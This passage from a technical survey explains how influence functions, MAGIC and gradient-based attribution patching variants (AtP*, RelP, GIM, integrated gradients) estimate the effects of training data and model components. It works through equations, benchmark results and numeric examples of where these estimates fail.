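In the flattest direction, the undamped formula overestimates the actual movement by a factor of 100. The damped formula is nearly right because damping happens to approximate the effect of stopping training early.

Finally, the change in the training examples' weights has to be small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. Setting one of 50,000 weights to zero is usually a small change, but removing a fifth of the data may not be.

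### Early tests on deep networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced influence functions to deep learning in 2017. The Hessian H of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so they avoided forming it. They used Hessian-vector products, which multiply H by one vector with about as much compute as a few gradient passes, and approximated H⁻¹∇f in repeated steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can take thousands of steps for each test example.

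The estimates often differed from the results of retraining. Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported in 2020 that the estimates' accuracy was fragile and depended on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of test example. Jacob Epifano and colleagues replied in 2023 that part of this fragility came from how the tests were designed. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025), Tan, Wu and colleagues retrained image classifiers without each of the 30 most influential examples and again found that the results had a low correlation with Koh and Liang's estimates.

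In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues studied what the formula measures when it doesn't match retraining. They separated the gap into parts, including damping, incomplete convergence, errors in the iterative solution and the linear approximation itself. Another part came from the starting point, because retraining begins from scratch while the formula describes a small move from the network's existing parameters. They concluded that practical estimates come closer to the proximal Bregman response function. This is the result of adjusting the trained network to raise its loss on the removed example, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. An influence estimate can therefore be accurate for this adjustment and still predict the result of retraining from scratch poorly.

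### Noise from retraining

Retraining itself gives a different answer each time unless the researcher fixes the random start and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of an estimate f̂ as two terms:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

Here f is the measurement after retraining on the reduced data, and the expectation is over random training runs. A better method can reduce the first term but not the second.

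Most recent tests use the linear datamodeling score. The researcher removes many random subsets of the training data, retrains without each one, computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements for each test example, and averages the correlations. The score can be 1 even if every predicted change is ten times too small, because it depends only on rankings.

Noise limits this score for every method. Suppose the true effects of removing different subsets have a standard deviation of 1, and a single training run adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Even perfect predictions of the average effects would have an ordinary correlation of only 0.45 with single retrainings. Averaging 50 runs for each subset would raise the correlation to 0.96. A low score from single retrainings is therefore weak evidence against an estimate unless the amount of noise is known.

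In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained each network design about 5,000 times, using 100 subsets of the training data and 50 random starts. This was feasible only because the networks were very small. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues instead propose predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Ilyas and Engstrom take the opposite approach, fixing all the randomness and asking how one particular run would have gone with different data.

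### One Newton step per example

The average of 100 observations showed that the influence function goes wrong when removing data changes H. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this for each example separately. If Hᵢ is example i's contribution to H, they replace H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ with

(H − Hᵢ)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

which is one step of Newton's method towards the minimum without example i. They then add up these corrected effects for a group, as with ordinary influence functions.

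In linear and logistic regression, the correction divides the influence by 1 − hᵢ. The leverage hᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit depends on example i. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 100 examples and 50 parameters, they average 0.5, and an example with that leverage has twice the effect that the influence function predicts. With 10,000 examples and 50 parameters, the average correction is about half a per cent.

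Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence functions on five classification tasks with images, sounds and emails. They converted each item into a fixed list of features, fitted a logistic regression, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, either at random or in clusters. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled ones stayed close to the results of refitting. In a task with 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish and 2,048 features, ordinary influence functions became accurate only with strong regularisation, which keeps H from changing much when examples are removed.

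The difference matters for finding mislabelled or malicious data. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled picture to the training set, ordinary influence functions underestimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that picture, so a search for suspicious examples that used them could miss it.

Correcting each example separately doesn't always help with a group. For the 20 observations above, the rescaled estimate is −20/99, or −0.202, against a true change of −0.25, because each correction accounts for only one missing observation. A Newton step for the whole group gives exactly −0.25, but it requires inverting a new matrix for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an upper bound on the gap between the two methods. The bound grows with the square of the number of removed examples, and it is small when different examples affect nearly perpendicular directions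 in parameter space, which is more likely with many parameters.

These tests refit only a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Retraining a whole network generally involves a non-convex loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, replace the global assumptions behind earlier error bounds with local ones, but their analysis also concerns convex losses.

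### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For a large network, researchers usually approximate H in stages. They start with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear functions of the parameters. They then discard all interactions between layers. K-FAC simplifies the matrix for each layer by assuming that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

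Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost at each stage, using networks small enough to compute H itself. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 pixels square, and varied their depth, width and length of training. Matrices closer to H generally gave better predictions of the results of retraining. H and Gauss–Newton gave the best predictions, and K-FAC gave the worst. In deeper networks every method did worse and the differences between methods were larger.

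The stage that added the most matrix error did not always lower the datamodeling score the most. After 10 passes through the data, replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix contributed less than 4% of the total matrix error but 72% of the fall in the score. After 1,000 passes, it contributed only 5% of the fall, while discarding the interactions between layers contributed 47%, the largest share. The part of H that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, which approaches zero as the network fits its training data.

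Wang and colleagues found a way to remove some of these errors in larger networks. The iterative method that Koh and Liang used repeats

v ← v − α(G + λI)v + α∇f

where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, I the identity matrix and α the step size. It approaches (G + λI)⁻¹∇f at the same speed as gradient descent in the table above, so the flattest directions take longest. Stopping early has the same effect as extra damping. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, multiplies each step by the EK-FAC inverse, which evens out the speeds. Starting from zero, the first step can reproduce the EK-FAC answer and later steps improve on it.

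ASTRA needed hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Its datamodeling score was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the estimates from several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for plain EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues separated the estimate into parts with different curvature and found that the flat directions, which an iterative method loses if it stops too early, were essential for good predictions.

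A score of 0.6 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Solving the equation more accurately removes the numerical error, but the equation describes a small move from a minimum that the training run may never have reached.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, drops the optimality condition and differentiates the training procedure itself. In the simplest case, each step of training updates the parameters by

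θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples in the current batch. Let Δₜ be the slope of the final measurement f with respect to the parameters at step t. At the end of training this is ∇f. The method then works backwards through the run:

1. For each example i in the batch at step t, add −η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · Δₜ₊₁ to the slope of f with respect to wᵢ.
2. Compute the slope one step earlier, Δₜ = Δₜ₊₁ − ηHₜΔₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss.

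This method needs only Hessian-vector products, not an inverse Hessian. If the run is long and stays near a minimum, the contributions in a direction with curvature h add up to η(1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …) = 1/h, so the classical influence function is a special case. If the run stops early, the sum has fewer terms and gives the distance covered by that point.

The backward calculation needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. An algorithm called REPLAY stores some of them and recomputes the rest. For a run of T steps, it takes about T + T log T training steps in total and stores about log T sets of parameters.

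Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and retrained with the same random start and batch order. MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, but those of EK-FAC and another method, TRAK, had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph.

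Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment separates errors that earlier tests had mixed together. They fix the randomness, which removes retraining noise, and take the slope from the actual training run, so incomplete convergence doesn't matter. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the measurement as a function of the data weights, the same kind of term the delta method drops. As expected, the score falls as they remove more of the data, up to 20%.

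Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the measurement with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction:

| Training | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Language model, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

For the language model, the linear approximation is no less accurate at 5% than at 1%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a fixed, already trained network and may change it only slightly. For the image classifier, which learns everything from the data in question, the approximation is noticeably less accurate at 5%.

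MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the slope. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and making them smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the part they differentiate makes that part smooth enough, but the method then misses the influence of data during those steps. Its predictions also apply to only one random start and batch order, so predicting the average over training runs requires repeating the calculation for several runs.

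Tan and colleagues also follow the training run, but work forwards, adding up estimated changes in an example's influence from one step to the next. They approximate each Hessian-vector product by the difference between two gradients. In one test, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems that included examples they had corrupted, then used the estimates to subtract the effect of those examples. The corrected model performed 8.2% better than the corrupted one and came within 2.4 percentage points of a model retrained without the bad data.

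### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Researchers often want to know which of millions of training sentences led a language model to learn a particular fact or rule. For this, a good ranking of the sentences matters more than an accurate prediction of each one's effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing a whole group of sentences from the training data. For example, they trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentence containing a reflexive such as "himself". If only the model trained on the full data preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", they had evidence that the removed sentences had taught the rule. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

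The researchers tested four grammatical rules and a collection of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models resembled GPT-2 and had trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Scoring all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they ranked a sample of five million sentences, using three approximations to H. One was K-FAC, and the simplest ignored curvature. On average the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the rule or fact being tested. How often they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation.

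A sentence can be influential without containing the fact, so this doesn't by itself show that the estimates were wrong. In support, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on grammatical rules by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that did not contain the rule lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

Other results are less favourable. Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that an influence method was worse than keyword search at retrieving text that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the EK-FAC correction, although it had improved predictions of retraining results in Hong and colleagues' small networks. A more accurate matrix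 may matter less for finding relevant text than for predicting the size of an effect.

Estimates based on one example at a time are especially unreliable when examples repeat the same information. Suppose a model recalls a fact with probability 1 − exp(−m) after training on m sentences that state it. With ten sentences, the probability is almost 1 and the slope with respect to each sentence's weight is 0.000045. The influence function therefore estimates that removing all ten would lower the probability by 0.00045, but the true drop is almost 1. Computing the slope exactly does not help, because the curve is nearly flat at ten sentences and steep near zero. Removing the whole group and retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, reveals the effect.

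### What each method costs

| Method | Main cost | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One run per removed set, or one per random start if averaging | Any measurement, for that set only |
| Bootstrap | 25 to 200 runs | Standard errors for every prediction |
| Koh and Liang's iteration | Thousands of steps per test example, plus a gradient for every training example | All removed sets, approximately |
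| EK-FAC | About two passes over the training data to fit the matrix, plus a gradient for every training example | All removed sets and many test examples, approximately |
| ASTRA | As EK-FAC, plus hundreds of steps per test example | All removed sets, approximately |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, per test example | All removed sets, to first order |

Before MAGIC, researchers could get accurate estimates for networks by training many models on random subsets of the training data and fitting a formula to the results. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as needing thousands of trained models, which makes them impractical at large scale.

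Which method needs the least computation depends on how many removals and how many test examples a researcher wants to study. Measuring the effect of removing each CIFAR-10 photograph on one prediction would take 50,000 retrainings. MAGIC estimates all 50,000 effects with the computation of three to five retrainings, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. But for 500 predictions, it would need as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 retrainings. To find out how removing one particular group of photographs changes those 500 predictions, a researcher can retrain once without the group, which gives the exact result for that random start.

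Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that EK-FAC and TRAK need 20 to 100 times as much compute as MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 prediction. But the compute EK-FAC and TRAK need hardly grows with the number of predictions, so somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions they start to need less than MAGIC, though they are less accurate.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass through training can give the influences on any weighted sum of predictions. Their method, SPELL, makes a limited number of these passes, pairs each with a forward calculation of derivatives, and uses the results to estimate the influences on every individual prediction. When 1% of the data was removed, SPELL with 50 passes for 500 predictions scored 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model. With 100 passes it scored 0.45 and 0.55. MAGIC,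 with all 500 passes, scored 0.91 and 0.995.

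## Gradient estimates of activation patching, 2023 to 2025

Exact patching takes one forward pass per component for every prompt pair, while attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers worked out when these estimates fail and proposed fixes that need little extra computation.

### First tests on GPT-2 Small

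Nanda tested the method on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In the other prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct completion is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The output score was the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Attribution patching gave estimates close to the exact effects for the outputs of attention heads and for most whole layers. It also did well on the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside a head. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can read from, which gives each of those positions an attention score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses the weights to average the positions' values.

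The gradient estimate did badly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Nanda attributes much of this to layer normalisation, which rescales the total to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose the total is the vector (1, 0) and normalisation divides it by its length. Replacing it with (0, 1) changes the normalised vector to (0, 1), but the linear approximation gives (1, 1), because at the starting point the slope along the vector's own direction is zero. Nanda suggested treating the divisor as a constant, which gives the right answer here. But if the replacement is (3, 0), the normalised vector stays at (1, 0), as the ordinary linear approximation predicts, while the constant divisor gives (3, 0). Kramár and colleagues concluded from this geometry that fixing the divisor should help when a patch changes the vector's direction a lot but its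 length only a little, and will usually not help when the patch is small.

The estimates were also poor for the first layer of neurons. In GPT-2 Small, this layer works largely as an extension of the table that assigns a vector to each token. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so a straight line from one token's vector to another passes through points the network never encounters.

### From components to circuits

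Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to the connections between components. The input to a later component is the sum of the outputs of earlier ones, so the score has the same slope with respect to every connection into that input. One backward pass therefore gives the slopes for all connections. The researchers multiplied each slope by the change in the earlier component's output and kept the connections with the largest absolute products as the circuit.

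Syed and colleagues compared the circuits found by attribution patching with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks. They did the same for ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Attribution patching recovered the hand-made circuits better on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a limited test.

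The individual estimates were much less accurate than this suggests. On a task about completing Python documentation, the R² between the estimates and the exact effects was only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues inferred that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. But the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here was 0.52, the square root of 0.27, so the estimates and the exact effects must have had almost the same standard deviation. The low slope may therefore reflect the weak correlation rather than a general overestimate.

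For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its old value to its new one and recorded the score along the way. The score levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated the change. All of these outliers were connections from the token vectors, which fits Nanda's explanation of the first layer. Discarding most connections with attribution patching and then running ACDC on the rest recovered the circuit better than attribution patching alone.

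### Saturation

Patching the highest-ranked components exposes any overestimates, so Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large exact effect and a low estimate. Many were queries and keys whose attention weight was saturated (so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in the attention score hardly moves it).

When a single key changes, the head's weight on that position is a sigmoid function of its attention score. If the patch moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to −4, the output falls from 0.998 to 0.018, a change of −0.98. The gradient estimate is the slope at 6, which is 0.0025, multiplied by the step of −10. This gives −0.025, about 40 times too small. For the reverse patch, from −4 to 6, the estimate is 0.18 and the true change is 0.98. A patch from 0 to 6 starts where the curve is steepest, so the estimate is too large, at 1.5 for a true change of 0.50.

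The delta method failed for μ² at μ = 0 because the slope there was zero, although the quantity could still vary. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching fails in the same way when the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far the network's output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. The divergence is zero for the unpatched run and never negative, so it has a minimum there. Every slope is therefore zero, and attribution patching gives zero for every component.

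The parallel with μ² is weaker for a saturated attention weight. The square has the same curvature everywhere, so the second-order delta method describes it exactly. A saturated sigmoid is nearly flat over a long stretch, and its curvature at the starting point is also close to zero. Corrections that use curvature or points along the path must account for this flatness. A slope near zero is also a poor warning sign in a network, because most components actually have little effect.

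For queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the softmax exactly:

1. Save the queries and keys from both prompts.
2. Combine the new query with the original keys, or the new key with the original queries, and recompute the attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in the weights by the slope of the output score with respect to the weights.

In the sigmoid example, step 2 gives the correct change of −0.98, and any remaining error comes from the slope in step 3. A direct calculation for keys would be slow, because each new key affects many queries and each query needs a new softmax over the whole prompt. But a new key changes only one attention score per query and leaves the other weights in the same proportions, which allows a shortcut. With this shortcut, the corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

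The correction works on a similar principle to Fisher's scale for correlations. Both apply a known curve exactly and use a linear approximation only where the function is nearly straight. Fisher's curve comes at the end of the calculation, so one transformation is enough. But a patched key also affects later layers with their own softmaxes, and the correction still approximates all of those linearly.

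### Cancellation

An estimate can also be near zero because two large effects almost cancel. Suppose a component raises the output score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its exact effect is 1. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the other by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the exact effect.

Changing the scale of the output score cannot fix this. Any smooth transformation of the score multiplies the slopes of both paths by the same number, so they cancel just as closely as before. The paths have to be separated. Kramár and colleagues do this with a procedure called GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes every component's estimate, and repeats this for each layer in turn. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. (It does not divide by L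 because dropping a component's own layer always gives zero.)

If the network in the example has 24 layers, dropping the layer that carries the negative path gives an estimate of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The result is (10 + 2.2)/23, or 0.53. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, and it may be enough to put the component on the list for checking.

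To show that cancellation occurs in practice, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. In the example this ratio is 10. For three neurons whose ranks GradDrop greatly improved, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

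### AtP* in practice

Kramár and colleagues combined the softmax correction with GradDrop and called the result AtP*. They tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing it with patching components in random order and with several methods that patch groups of components and then search the groups with large effects. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and check the components with the largest exact effects.

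Plain attribution patching found the important components with far fewer passes than any of these alternatives, and AtP* usually improved on it. The advantage was only somewhat smaller on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues also measured how many passes it took to find 90% of the important components instead of all of them, and found that AtP* missed only a small minority.

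GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. It was most useful for a single prompt pair. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging the absolute values of the estimates over many prompts removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for single pairs. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They measured how well the methods ranked components, but did not report how close the estimated effects were to the exact ones. They are less sure about patching whole layers, where exact patching needs fewer passes anyway.

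### A limit on what the ranking missed

To find out whether an important component lies further down the ranking, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. They estimate a component's effect by subtracting the average effect of subsets without it from the average effect of subsets that contain it. If pairs of components interact, this estimate has a bias equal to the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with the others.

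They then choose a threshold θ and, for each component outside the top 1,024, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. If every test rejects at the 1% level, they can say with 99% confidence that none of these components has an effect that large. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because the conclusion can be wrong only if a component does have an effect of at least θ and its own test wrongly rejects that hypothesis. The smallest θ for which every test rejects is the upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking missed. Like Fieller's method for ratios, this procedure inverts a test.

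The tests behind the limit assume that the average effects are roughly normal. Kramár and colleagues note that a bootstrap might be more reliable but would take more computation. Strong interactions could also make the limit too low, because the confidence level covers only sampling error. In one trial, the tests needed fairly few samples to identify the largest component that AtP* had missed.

### Relevance patching

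Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the slopes themselves. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed to explain which inputs led to a network's output. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass follows different rules:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
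|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Neuron's activation function | Write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Multiplication of two activations | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | No change |

RelP's rule for activation functions shows how this can help. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU function, xΦ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function. At x = −0.75 its slope is almost exactly zero. Moving x to 1 raises the output by 1.01, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 0.001. RelP instead uses Φ(−0.75), or 0.227, as the slope, which gives an estimate of 0.227 × 1.75, or 0.40. That is less than half the true change, but it is no longer close to zero.

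*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP as taking the gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original. The ordinary gradient estimate becomes accurate as the patch gets smaller, but RelP's generally does not, because it uses the slope of a different function. For a very small step from −0.75, the true change is almost zero relative to the step, but RelP gives 0.227 times the step.

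Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Some of the correlations were:

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Neuron-layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
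| Gemma 2 2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models; the exception was GPT-2 Small's attention outputs. RelP's estimates were still fairly inaccurate for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. All the prompts came from one task, and correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. The experiments also didn't use a special rule for attention, so a saturated softmax could still hide an effect.

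RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. In another test, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, it found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages slopes over several points along the path, and this test used ten. Unlike attribution patching, RelP requires researchers to choose rules for each kind of network.

### Self-repair and GIM

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines attention heads that find the same information in two places. Suppose a head gives three positions attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The softmax weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. Lowering the first score by 10 reduces the output by only 0.003, because the softmax moves the weight to the second position, which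 has the same value. Lowering both scores by 10 reduces the output by 0.98.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that the gradient nearly vanishes in such cases. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the slope of the output score with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If every position with a substantial weight contributes equally, the differences in the sum are zero wherever sₖ is large. In the example, only the third position adds to the sum, and its weight is 0.003.

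Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications or GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the slope of the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example the third position's weight rises to 0.039, and the slopes with respect to the two large scores rise with it.
- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant.
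- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product at X = 3 is 180. The gradient estimates that setting X to 0 would remove 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key. Halving it gives 180.

The halving is exact only when both factors depend fully on the activation that changes. Edin and colleagues call the halving an oversimplification because a component's output may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

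GIM and AtP* are designed to estimate different quantities. In the three-position example, the small gradient is a reasonable estimate of the small effect of patching one score. GIM gives a larger number because it is designed to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. The method is based on the assumption that a patch always changes all the interacting scores, which Edin and colleagues say may not hold for every network or patch. A researcher who wants to rank components for individual checking needs the effect of a single patch, but someone looking for everything that contributes to a behaviour may prefer the joint effect.

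On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits for several tasks in four language models, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much of the network's performance its circuits preserved, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 1.56 for the best variant using integrated gradients. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer. GIM did about as well as integrated gradients on a second measure, which tests how closely circuits match the full network's behaviour. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, since only the first measure uses the sign of each estimate.

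Of the three changes, the softmax change seems to contribute least. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time and used GIM to find the important words in a prompt, which takes less computation than finding circuits. They scored each version by how far the model's prediction fell when those words were removed. For Gemma 2 2B answering yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed divisor and 0.09 without the halving.

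Zhang and Wang object that AtP* and GIM correct for nonlinearity only at particular operations, while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch.

### Log-probability or logit difference

The last nonlinear step is the conversion of logits into probabilities, and a researcher can leave it out by choosing a different output score. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a patch moves the difference between their logits, in a straight line, from 6 to −4 or back again. For the answer that starts ahead in the first case, the changes are:

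| Output score | 6 to −4, exact | 6 to −4, estimate | −4 to 6, exact | −4 to 6, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −0.025 | 4.02 | 9.82 |
| Probability | −0.98 | −0.025 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Log-probability levels off as the probability approaches 1. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability but 9.2 to the log-odds. Probability levels off near both 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

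As with an odds ratio, one can make the estimate on the scale that is closer to linear and convert it afterwards. In the table, subtracting 10 from a logit difference of 6 gives −4, which converts to the correct probability of 0.018. The conversion has to be done separately for each prompt, because the average change in logits doesn't determine the average change in probability.

The choice of score can also change the conclusion, even when every effect is computed exactly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. A ratio measuring how much the last token of the subject's name stands out was 4.33 when effects were scored by probability and 1.22 when they were scored by logit difference. Statisticians who change scale are still estimating the same quantity, but these two scores lead to different conclusions about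 which positions matter.

Logit difference compares the right answer with a specific wrong one, and the choice of wrong answer may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. Kramár and colleagues used log-probability partly for this reason, although they expected logit difference to suit attribution patching better. When they tried other scores on IOI prompts, AtP* ranked components about as well. This makes sense for a single prompt with two main answers, because converting logit difference to log-probability multiplies every component's estimate by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The multiplier varies across prompts, however, and with log-probability the prompts on which the network is most confident contribute almost nothing.

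The direction of the patch mattered more. AtP* did noticeably worse when Kramár and colleagues put activations from the original prompt into the run on the other prompt than when they did the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

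## Correcting patching estimates with curvature, paths and exact measurements

AtP*, RelP and GIM change how the gradient passes through particular operations. A second approach instead collects more information about how the output score changes between the old activation and the new one. A third patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the other components.

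### Averaging the slope along the patch

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the starting activation. Let h(t) = M(a + tδ) be the score when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way to its new value. By the chain rule its slope is ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, and the fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

The exact effect is therefore the displacement times the average slope along the path. A researcher can approximate that average by computing the slope at several points.

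Averaging slopes along the path corrects the estimate for the saturated sigmoid patched from 6 to −4. The slope at 6 alone gave −0.025. The slopes at 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 average 0.098, and multiplying by the change in input, −10, gives −0.980, which matches the exact change to three decimal places. Almost all of this estimate comes from the slopes near the middle of the path, where the sigmoid is steep.

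*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this average as integrated gradients, a way to divide a prediction among a network's inputs. All inputs move together from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values. Each input's share is its change from the baseline times its average slope, and the shares add up to the total change in the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true total, and they recommend checking the sum every time.

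With more than one input, each input's share of the credit depends on the path. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first moves from 0 to 1 while the second moves from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, the first input is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. Changing one input at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. When only one activation moves, there is no credit to divide, and the average slope gives the exact effect of that patch.

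### Blending the two prompts

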